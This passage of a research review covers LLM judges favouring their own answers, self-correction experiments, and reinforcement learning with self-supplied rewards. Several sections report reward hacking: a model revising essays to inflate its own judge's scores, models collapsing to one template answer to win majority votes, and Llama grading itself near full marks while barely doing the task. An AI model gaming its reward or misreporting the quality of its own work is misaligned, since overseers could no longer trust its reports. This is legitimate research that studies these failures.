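On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.8, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 6.0, and GPT-5 at 20. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on the programming tests, and a ratio between two small error rates can be large.

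Pombal and colleagues also asked whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, since it writes better code than most of the others. They grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges graded them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next hardest.

This control is weaker than replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge's own failed programs always come from problems it got at least partly wrong, but it may have solved some of the problems that other models failed. If GPT-5 misread a problem, it could write a faulty program and later approve it because of the same misreading, even on a problem that most judges find no harder than others. The high ratios are strong evidence of undeserved credit, but they do not show that the judge favours programs because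 it wrote them.

On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points higher than expected from its usual strictness. Google's small Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher, but the Llama judges showed no such pattern. A majority vote of five large judges served as the reference, because HealthBench has no answer key. Judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

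On IFEval, self-preference was about equal with rubrics and simple scores, and much stronger when judges chose directly between two answers, as in most earlier studies. Seeing both answers side by side may make it easier for a judge to recognise its own. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely associated with a judge's ability to recognise its own answers than with perplexity, which conflicts with the familiarity results above. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, since a predictable style gives a judge little reason to think that a text meets a requirement such as having no commas.

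### Judges that mark their own answers down

Not all judges favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

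The baseline for each model was how often it picked a designated answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 failed a basic test of picking the clearly better of two answers. Among the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers, four disfavoured them, and three were roughly neutral.

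The baseline fails to remove a judge's general taste in style, as it is meant to, because it counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one. It therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses consistently, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers will appear to favour itself, even if it would treat anyone else's long answer in the same way. The method can detect that a judge prefers its own answers, but not whether it prefers them because it recognises them as its own or because they are familiar.

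It also depends on two language models to decide which answers are equally good, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If both underrate a certain kind of answer, a judge that correctly prefers it will look biased. The researchers chose difficult pairs for a human check, and people who grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of those pairs. This supports the method for the average pair, but less so for any single model, because its answers may share a feature that the scorers misjudge.

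These choices help to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to mark itself down here and to favour itself on LiveCodeBench. In the programming test, its program had failed in every case, so misreading the task in the same way when writing and judging would raise its score. Yang and colleagues used pairs that were supposed to be equally good, where such errors matter less and taste matters more, so the model could mark itself down for style even if it overlooks its own bugs.

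### Accepting corrections to its own work

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested the effect of authorship through revision decisions. They had four mid-range models write drafts for IFEval tasks and kept the drafts that failed the official checking program. For each one, they found a small edit that the program confirmed would fix an error without breaking anything else. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model made the same decision without that conversation history.

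A test on 85 drafts found no sign that models defend their own writing. Authors rejected 15.3% of valid corrections and outsiders rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

As Guey and Bougault acknowledge, the comparison is weakened because the outsider was always a different model, and some models are stricter than others. Authors' rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5%, while outsiders' ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Strict outsiders could therefore hide some defensiveness by the authors. Giving the draft to a fresh copy of the same model would have isolated the effect of having written it.

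Even without that problem, the result would not contradict the studies that found self-preference. Here, the model that wrote the answer decides whether to accept a specific edit, with the instruction in view. It does not have to find the error or choose between its answer and a rival's. The edits also involve simple matters such as capital letters and missing words. A model can easily see that an edit removes a comma it hadn't noticed using, but if it misunderstands a mathematics problem, it may find the correct answer no more convincing than its own.

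### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge can also favour a model it has helped to train. Developers often use a strong model to write example answers and train a smaller *student* model on them. If the strong model later judges the student, it grades answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and found that judges favoured related students across several models and benchmarks.

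The experiments covered three cases: the judge was the same model that wrote the training examples, one of the two was derived from the other, or both belonged to the same family. The student model trained on those examples always wrote its own answers, so the judge was not strictly recognising its own work. Familiar style is a more natural explanation for the judge's preference, though the student may also have learned the judge's mistakes.

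Li and colleagues found preference leakage harder to detect than the biases identified in earlier studies. A rule against self-evaluation would not prevent it, because the judge and the student are different models and may come from different companies. To rule it out, an evaluator would need to know which model wrote the student's training examples, and developers do not always publish that.

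## Experiments in which a model checks and revises its own answers

Defenders of self-evaluation often argue that checking an answer is easier than finding one. If this is true for language models, a model could catch many of its own mistakes without access to ground truth.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as the generation–verification gap. A model writes many answers to each question and then judges them, and the researchers discard the ones it rates poorly. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For pass-or-fail verdicts pooled over all questions, the terms of the inflation formula give:

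**Gap = bp / (bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)) − b**

As before, b is the model's true accuracy, p is the share of correct answers that pass, and q is the share of wrong answers that fail. The gap is positive whenever a correct answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one.

On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen2 72B was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%. On trivia questions, it was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering added less than 0.3 points. A model can check a sudoku by applying a few rules to the grid, but if it doesn't know a fact, it has little to check an answer against. Applying even simple rules takes some skill, though, and three smaller Qwen2 models had gains close to zero on sudoku.

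Self-evaluation can be inaccurate even when the gap is positive. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and when it checks its answers, it passes 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the answers that pass raises accuracy from 70% to 78.7%. But the model passes 84.5% of its answers, so its pass rate overstates its original accuracy by 14.5 points. The gap can also be negative. In the inequality example, the model answers 19 one time in ten and 20 otherwise. If it always counts 20 when judging, it rejects every correct answer.

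Models can sometimes recognise facts they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on stock prices and basketball scores that had received moderate coverage. However, the wrong answers in these tests came from the researchers, and a model may reject those more easily than its own mistakes. After training on a changed fact, the open models gave the new answer but often still approved the old one.

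### Revision with and without an oracle

A simple experiment can isolate what an oracle, meaning access to the true labels, contributes. A model answers a question, reviews its answer and tries again. In one version, researchers compare each answer with the true label and stop once one is correct. In the other, the model decides whether to keep its answer. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the evaluator, but it can't show what would happen if the model trained on its own verdicts.

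In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both versions with up to two rounds of revision. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Model and test | First answer | True label decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
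| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Revision changes accuracy by the share of answers it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. When the true label is used to choose which answers to revise, the model never revises a correct one, so accuracy cannot fall, however badly the model reviews its work. Without the label, both models made more answers wrong than they corrected.

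On a multiple-choice test, using the label to reject a wrong answer also leaves fewer options to choose from. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses among the remaining four would find the correct one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The model reached 89.7%, so this kind of guessing could account for most of its gain.

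Huang and colleagues traced the improvements reported for two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, to this use of true labels. They also found other unfair comparisons, including a constrained writing task in which the revision prompt contained more informative instructions than the first-draft prompt. When they moved those instructions to the first-draft prompt, the initial score was 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. Having copies of a model debate one another improved accuracy on GSM8K, but a majority vote over the same number of responses was more accurate. With nine responses, voting scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%.

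Oracle tests are still useful for studying whether a model can fix an error once someone has found it, but their scores are easy to misread. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that was told whenever its answer was wrong went from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options. Its starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing, and two further random guesses, each excluding the answers already marked wrong, would have raised that score to about 73%.

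### Puzzles and plans

Puzzles should suit self-checking, because their rules are explicit and a program can apply them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring it had to give connected points different colours. In Blocksworld, it had to plan a sequence of moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 revised its answers for up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 itself or a program checked them.

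| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Program checks 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback. The researchers repeated the same question until the program accepted an answer, which is best-of-n selection with an oracle. This worked about as well as telling GPT-4 that its previous answer was wrong, so most of the gain seems to come from having many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one. The exception was Blocksworld, where pointing out the first faulty move raised accuracy to 87%.

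On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so it kept replacing correct answers until it ran out of rounds. It wrongly passed only 25 of 382 incorrect solutions, so shared errors were not the main problem. On Game of 24, 87% of its verdicts were right, but only 5% of its first answers were correct. If its error rates were the same on those first answers, about 71% of the ones it passed would be wrong.

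A later study got much better results from self-checking on the same kind of task. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told Gemini 1.5 Pro to go through a plan one action at a time, look up the conditions for each action, check that they were met, and write down the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five checks. When a program did the checking instead, accuracy was 91.5%.

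Most of the improvement came from the detail in the checking instructions. On problems with three to seven blocks, the full instructions raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Removing the rules of the domain from the checking prompt lowered the final accuracy to 74.4%. Also removing the numbered steps lowered it to 64.0%, and leaving only a general request to evaluate the plan carefully lowered it to 57.5%. The model also stopped sooner with the general request, which means it approved plans more readily.

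The improvement depended on the task having complete written rules, but not on the newest systems, since the models were from October 2024. Most of the remaining errors were bad plans that the model approved. On the larger problems, a program still did better than self-critique, reaching 92.7% on the test set against 79.5%.

### Essays revised for their own judge

Essays have no such rules, and a model can keep revising them to suit the judge. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers repeated this five times, using GPT-3.5 for both roles and then GPT-4 for both. Three human graders with a background in the humanities scored each draft against the same criteria,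 and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. By the last revision, the human scores were falling while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept improving for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores improved little after the first revision and sometimes fell.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge, being the same model, misread the criteria in the same way. But another copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each draft without seeing the earlier exchange, gave scores that stayed close to the human graders'. So the inflated scores came partly from the judge's access to that exchange, not from its weights alone. Perhaps a judge that has just asked for vivid details gives credit for any attempt to add them.

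The researchers tested this by varying how many earlier rounds each role could see. When the writer and judge both saw one round, or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the divergence was larger with three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the difference between judge and human scores was not statistically significant. With so few essays, that doesn't prove the difference had disappeared, but it does suggest having a fresh copy of the model score the final draft as a simple precaution.

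GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Its scores were also higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. The experiment produced rising scores and falling quality without any training, just by having a model repeatedly revise its work for an imperfect judge.

### What newer models can and cannot check

The claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is now too broad. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. All five improved on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

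The gains were smaller where the models had less to check their answers against. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy barely rose. In another reasoning test, gains tended to be larger on tasks whose answers were easier to check, although language models judged how easy that was. The study did not compare revision with a majority vote over several attempts, so some of the smaller gains may not have justified the extra computing.

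In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues repeated the oracle comparison on multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. They tested five models, including DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model*, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers. When R1 revised its answers on its own, its accuracy rose only from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the four other models did no better than before. Human crowdworkers with no special expertise, given the same chance to revise, improved from 83% to 88%.

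The models' revisions showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Revision may still lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, revises 5% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, and fixes a third of the wrong answers it revises. Out of 100 answers, it makes 4 right answers wrong and corrects fewer than 2 wrong ones. To raise its accuracy, it would have to revise wrong answers more than 12 times as often as right ones.

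Telling a model that its answer was wrong did not always help it find the right one. When an oracle told each model which answers were wrong, R1 corrected 41% of its errors, GPT-4o corrected 33%, and the Llama and Mistral models corrected about 17%. Guessing at random among the other three options would have corrected 33%, so the weaker models must have kept returning to the rejected answer or favouring another wrong one.

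Reasoning models may gain little from an extra check because they have already checked their work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The measure is crude, but the models that used such phrases most also gained least from judging their own finished answers. Song and colleagues had found that this gain, as a share of the possible improvement, grew with training compute. They studied older models without reasoning training, and the trend doesn't seem to hold for reasoning models.

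After a model has checked its own work, the remaining mistakes are the ones its checks tend to miss. Judges from other model families are better at catching these. In the same study, selecting answers with a judge from another family brought larger gains than self-evaluation, and the gains shrank as the judge and the assessed model became more alike. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers when those answers were their own. In *RiddleBench* (2025), for example, the reasoning model QwQ 32B identified 44.1% of flawed solutions by another model but only 17.3% of its own. Its own errors may have been subtler, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge being prone to the same errors.

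*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. A model may also correct errors it doesn't recognise. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to mathematics problems as wrong, but corrected 43 when asked to revise them without hints.

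Progress on open-ended work is less clear. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays and legal questions. An answer succeeded only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about ten items. When the models revised on their own, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns, and GPT-5's rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

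Gemini reached 75.8% when it could see the checklist and 94.7% when it was told which items it had missed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but struggle to identify what needs correcting. However, the checklist also gave Gemini the examiners' criteria, which it could not have learned just by checking its answer more carefully. GPT-4.1 both identified the missed items and graded the next version, so part of the rise to 94.7% may reflect answers that GPT-4.1 accepted even though they did not fully meet the criteria.

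## Training experiments in which a model supplies its own reward

When a model trains on its own verdicts, the updated model gives the next verdicts, so a bad verdict can affect later verdicts as well as later answers.

### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Reinforcement learning with true labels repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, with enough randomness that they differ.
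2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The training process adjusts the weights slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

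Suppose 4 of a problem's 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal.

A *majority-vote reward* changes only the second step. The program finds the model's most frequent answer to the problem and rewards every answer that matches it, so nobody has to know the right answer. The method relies on a model's most frequent answer usually being more likely to be right than a single answer.

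Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a problem 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 20%. In a typical set of ten answers, the most common wrong answer wins the vote with five, so those five get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.5, which gives the winning answer an advantage of 0.5 and every other answer, including the right one, an advantage of −0.5. With true labels, the right answer would have an advantage of 0.7 and all the others −0.3.

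He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far such an update can go. They consider the usual training objective, which balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the current model. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the best the update can achieve is:

New p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

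In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by a fixed factor. A real training step covers only part of this distance. If each update doubles the odds, the probabilities change as follows:

| Updates | Vote: wrong answer | Vote: right answer | True labels: wrong answer | True labels: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 38% | 46% |
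| 2 | 80% | 12% | 26% | 63% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 16% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 5% | 93% |

With the vote, the average reward rises from 50% to 97% while accuracy falls from 30% to 2%. The right answer sometimes wins the vote by chance, which can interrupt this trend. This happens about 14% of the time with 16 answers and about 3% with 64.

If the model initially gives the right answer 50% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, the same process raises accuracy from 50% to 97%. He et al. call this *sharpening*: the model gives its most common answer more and more often, whether or not it is right. Majority voting improves accuracy when the model's most common answers are mostly right, as they often are at first.

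### From early gains to one answer for every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. At each training step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The problems came from three collections: 12,000 from the MATH dataset; 919 from past rounds of the AIME, a difficult American school competition; and 17,398 from DAPO, which draws mainly on a website for competition training. The researchers then measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

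On MATH and the AIME problems, voting did about as well as true labels. On DAPO, accuracy with voting at first rose about as fast as with true labels, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the true-label run's final accuracy, and then fell steeply. The true-label run kept improving slowly after that point. Peak accuracy with voting was about double the original model's on all three collections.

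The reward jumped just as accuracy fell and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour, so the problem was not visible from the reward alone. When the researchers read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy is ideal for earning a majority-vote reward, because if a model answers 20 to everything, every vote is unanimous and every answer gets full marks.

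This collapse is worse than the failure in the worked case, where the model settles on a wrong answer to one problem but still tries to solve it. A template answer doesn't depend on the problem, so the model also gets problems wrong that it used to answer correctly. The same collapse happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. They could stop training in time by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Training also stayed stable when they took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed, because the model could no longer earn more reward by matching its own new majority answer. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes and reached about the same accuracy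 as training on the whole collection with true labels. They could identify the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities.

### What happens to the labels before a collapse

He et al. saw the same rise and fall when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on DAPO. They varied four training settings and tried five rewards that a model can supply for itself, including majority voting and several measures of its confidence. Performance eventually declined in nearly every combination. With the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

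The number of training problems had a clearer effect. Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. This is probably because, as Shafayat and colleagues also suggest, the model's answers soon agree on every problem in a small set. When all the answers to a problem match, their advantages are zero and the problem no longer changes the model. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the answers differ, and each one rewards the model for becoming more consistent.

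*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether wrong votes cause the collapse. Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on DAPO in three ways: with true labels, with the majority vote, and with the majority vote but without the problems on which it was wrong. Ordinary voting produced a gain and then a rapid decline. The share of correct votes had been falling steadily before the steep part of the decline. Training without the wrong votes remained stable.

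This is the most direct evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse, but removing the wrongly labelled problems also removes many of the hardest ones. Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse just by using easier problems, so some of the benefit may have come from the reduced difficulty. A cleaner test would compare this with removing equally hard problems on which the vote was right, if there were enough of them.

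Wang and colleagues also tried replacing 20% of the votes with true labels. When they chose the problems at random, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 32.2% on six mathematics tests, compared with 32.0% for votes alone and 41.1% for true labels throughout. The average rose to 37.1% when they used a small classifier to predict where a true label would change the training signal most, labelled those problems, and left out other votes that looked unreliable. For several ways of choosing which problems to label, training on the labelled problems alone worked better than also training on votes for the rest. A modest number of true labels may therefore help little if wrong votes still dominate the remaining training data.

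Overall accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models by majority vote on mathematics benchmark problems and tracked each problem separately. The models reliably solved about 44.5% of the problems from the start. They learned to solve only 0.7%, while their accuracy fell on 21.6% that they could initially solve.

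The damage depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5 7B on 13.8% and Qwen3 4B on 0.8%. Llama's reported accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on other problems outweighed the losses.

On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer initially won about 58% of the votes. By the last third of training, it almost never won. Sharpening on each problem separately can't easily explain this, since it should make the leading answer more common. Chance may have decided some close votes, but training on other problems probably also contributed.

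Lin and colleagues found an early warning of falling accuracy that needs no true labels. The majority answers to many problems changed often from step to step before settling, and accuracy tended to fall only after that. When the researchers reduced the rewards during the unstable period, gave some credit to common minority answers, and skipped some updates on problems whose majority answer had settled after a contest between answers, Llama's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. However, votes also settle when the model is right, so stable votes are not in themselves a bad sign.

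### Other models and other rewards

Many of the encouraging results come from Qwen models trained on mathematics, and other models often gain less. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several Qwen and Llama models using 1,024 training problems. Majority-vote rewards produced lasting gains only in the mathematics-specialised Qwen models. Qwen2.5 3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

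Rahman and colleagues made the majority-vote reward useful for Llama 3.2 3B by training the base model on examples with written-out reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. Similar examples that gave only the final solution did not have this effect. Further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain from the reasoning examples but did not replace them. So the effect of self-supplied rewards depends a good deal on what the model has learned beforehand.

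Voting is awkward for programming because two correct programs can look different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four rewards based on how confident a model is in the text it writes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. The most successful reward raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 16.6% after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% that a reward from program tests produced after 100 steps. But accuracy then levelled off or declined with all four rewards, and with one it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

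The models had learned to give short answers, which make it easier to be confident. The average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained on program tests. These collapses show that a self-supplied reward can fail even without voting, though the shortcut here is to write text that is easy to predict rather than to give answers that agree with each other.

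### Letting the model write its own grade

Majority-vote and confidence rewards are indirect forms of self-evaluation. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested a direct form, in which a model answers a question and then grades itself from 0 to 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

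One version of the experiment used the model's grade of its own work as the reward. A second kept the same prompt and self-grading but based the reward only on an external score. Comparing the first two versions separates the effect of rewarding the self-grade from ordinary overconfidence. A third version used the external score without self-grading.

When the self-grade set the reward, grades rose well above accuracy. The gap was largest for summaries, at about 0.92 out of a possible 1, and was about 0.20 for film reviews. For Llama's summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the version without self-grading. Llama had mostly stopped attempting the tasks and was getting its reward from the self-grade alone.

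When the reward ignored the self-grade, the gap was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but still about 0.55 for summaries. The summary figure exaggerates overconfidence because the external score was ROUGE, a word-overlap measure on which even a good summary can score far below 1. Both versions used the same scoring, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence than either number alone.

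Africa and Ting prove that awarding oneself full marks is the best strategy in a simplified version of this set-up. If the top grade is always available and honest work earns less than the top grade on average, giving the top grade always yields a higher reward. In their experiment, ordinary training found this strategy within a few hundred rounds. But grade inflation doesn't always prevent a model from learning the task. Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while also inflating its grades.

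These were small models with an unusually easy way to cheat. A model under a majority-vote reward can't write down its own reward, because it has to produce answers that match. Self-evaluation may also work better as a reward when the judging step is separate and the task is easy to check. He et al. trained two Qwen3 models on arithmetic puzzles, with the model's own verdict on whether each solution reached the target number as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the model had begun exploiting them, but then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

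### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The worked case follows a single problem, but training combines many problems into each update. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that this makes wrong votes much less harmful than they seem. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, they found that a problem's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest came from the other problems, which adjust the same weights. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the answer to its own problem, and the harm depends mainly on whether the effects of wrong labels on different problems add up.

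For each problem, the label's error is the weight change from training on the vote minus the weight change from training on the true label, so it is zero when the vote is right. *Error coherence* is the degree to which wrong labels on different problems push training in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measure it as the average alignment between pairs of errors, where 0 means their directions are unrelated and 1 means they are the same.

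A hundred equal errors add up to only about 10 times the size of one if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel, but to 100 times if they share a direction. The changes from training on true labels share a direction, so their total grows roughly in proportion to batch size once the batch is large. The total of errors in unrelated directions grows only with the square root of batch size, so it becomes small by comparison.

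Let R be the size of the part of the combined error that pushes sideways, away from the direction of the true-label update, as a fraction of that update. Wilson and colleagues show that:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of problems in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The typical sizes of one problem's sideways error and of its true-label change are s_e and s_g, and ρ_e and ρ_g are the coherence of each. If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, even if most votes are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, R never falls below a floor:

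**Floor = ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)**

Suppose half the votes are wrong, errors and true-label changes are equally large, and the true-label changes have a coherence of 0.02, close to one of the values the researchers measured. If the errors are incoherent, the sideways push is 29% of the true-label update for a batch of 256 problems and 5% for a batch of 10,000. If the errors also have a coherence of 0.02, the sideways push is 54% for the smaller batch and 50% for the larger one, and increasing the batch size further cannot bring it below 50%.

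### Measuring the direction of an update

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues calculated the vote update and the true-label update from the same answers by five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite directions. Two true-label updates from different problems had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because each set of problems adds its own noise. A vote update and a true-label update from different problems were usually about as similar as two true-label updates.

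Correcting for this noise gave estimated cosines of 1.00 to 1.01 for all five models. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.) On Qwen3 4B, the errors were about as incoherent as those from a purely random reward, while the true-label changes shared a clear direction. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the first training batch, but the combined vote update still pushed the model toward the right answer on 82% of them.

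A second test changed true labels deliberately, so that the researchers could vary the number of errors separately from their coherence. They used 636 problems and Qwen3 1.7B:

| Share of rewards changed | Cosine, changed at random | Cosine, changed by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The shared rule gave the wrong reward to the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so every error favoured short answers. With 31% of the rewards changed in this way, the update pointed slightly away from the direction given by the true labels. The same number of random changes left the direction intact, although that estimate was too noisy for a confidence interval. Random changes also made the update smaller. In theory, changing 30% of rewards at random shrinks it to 40% of its original size.

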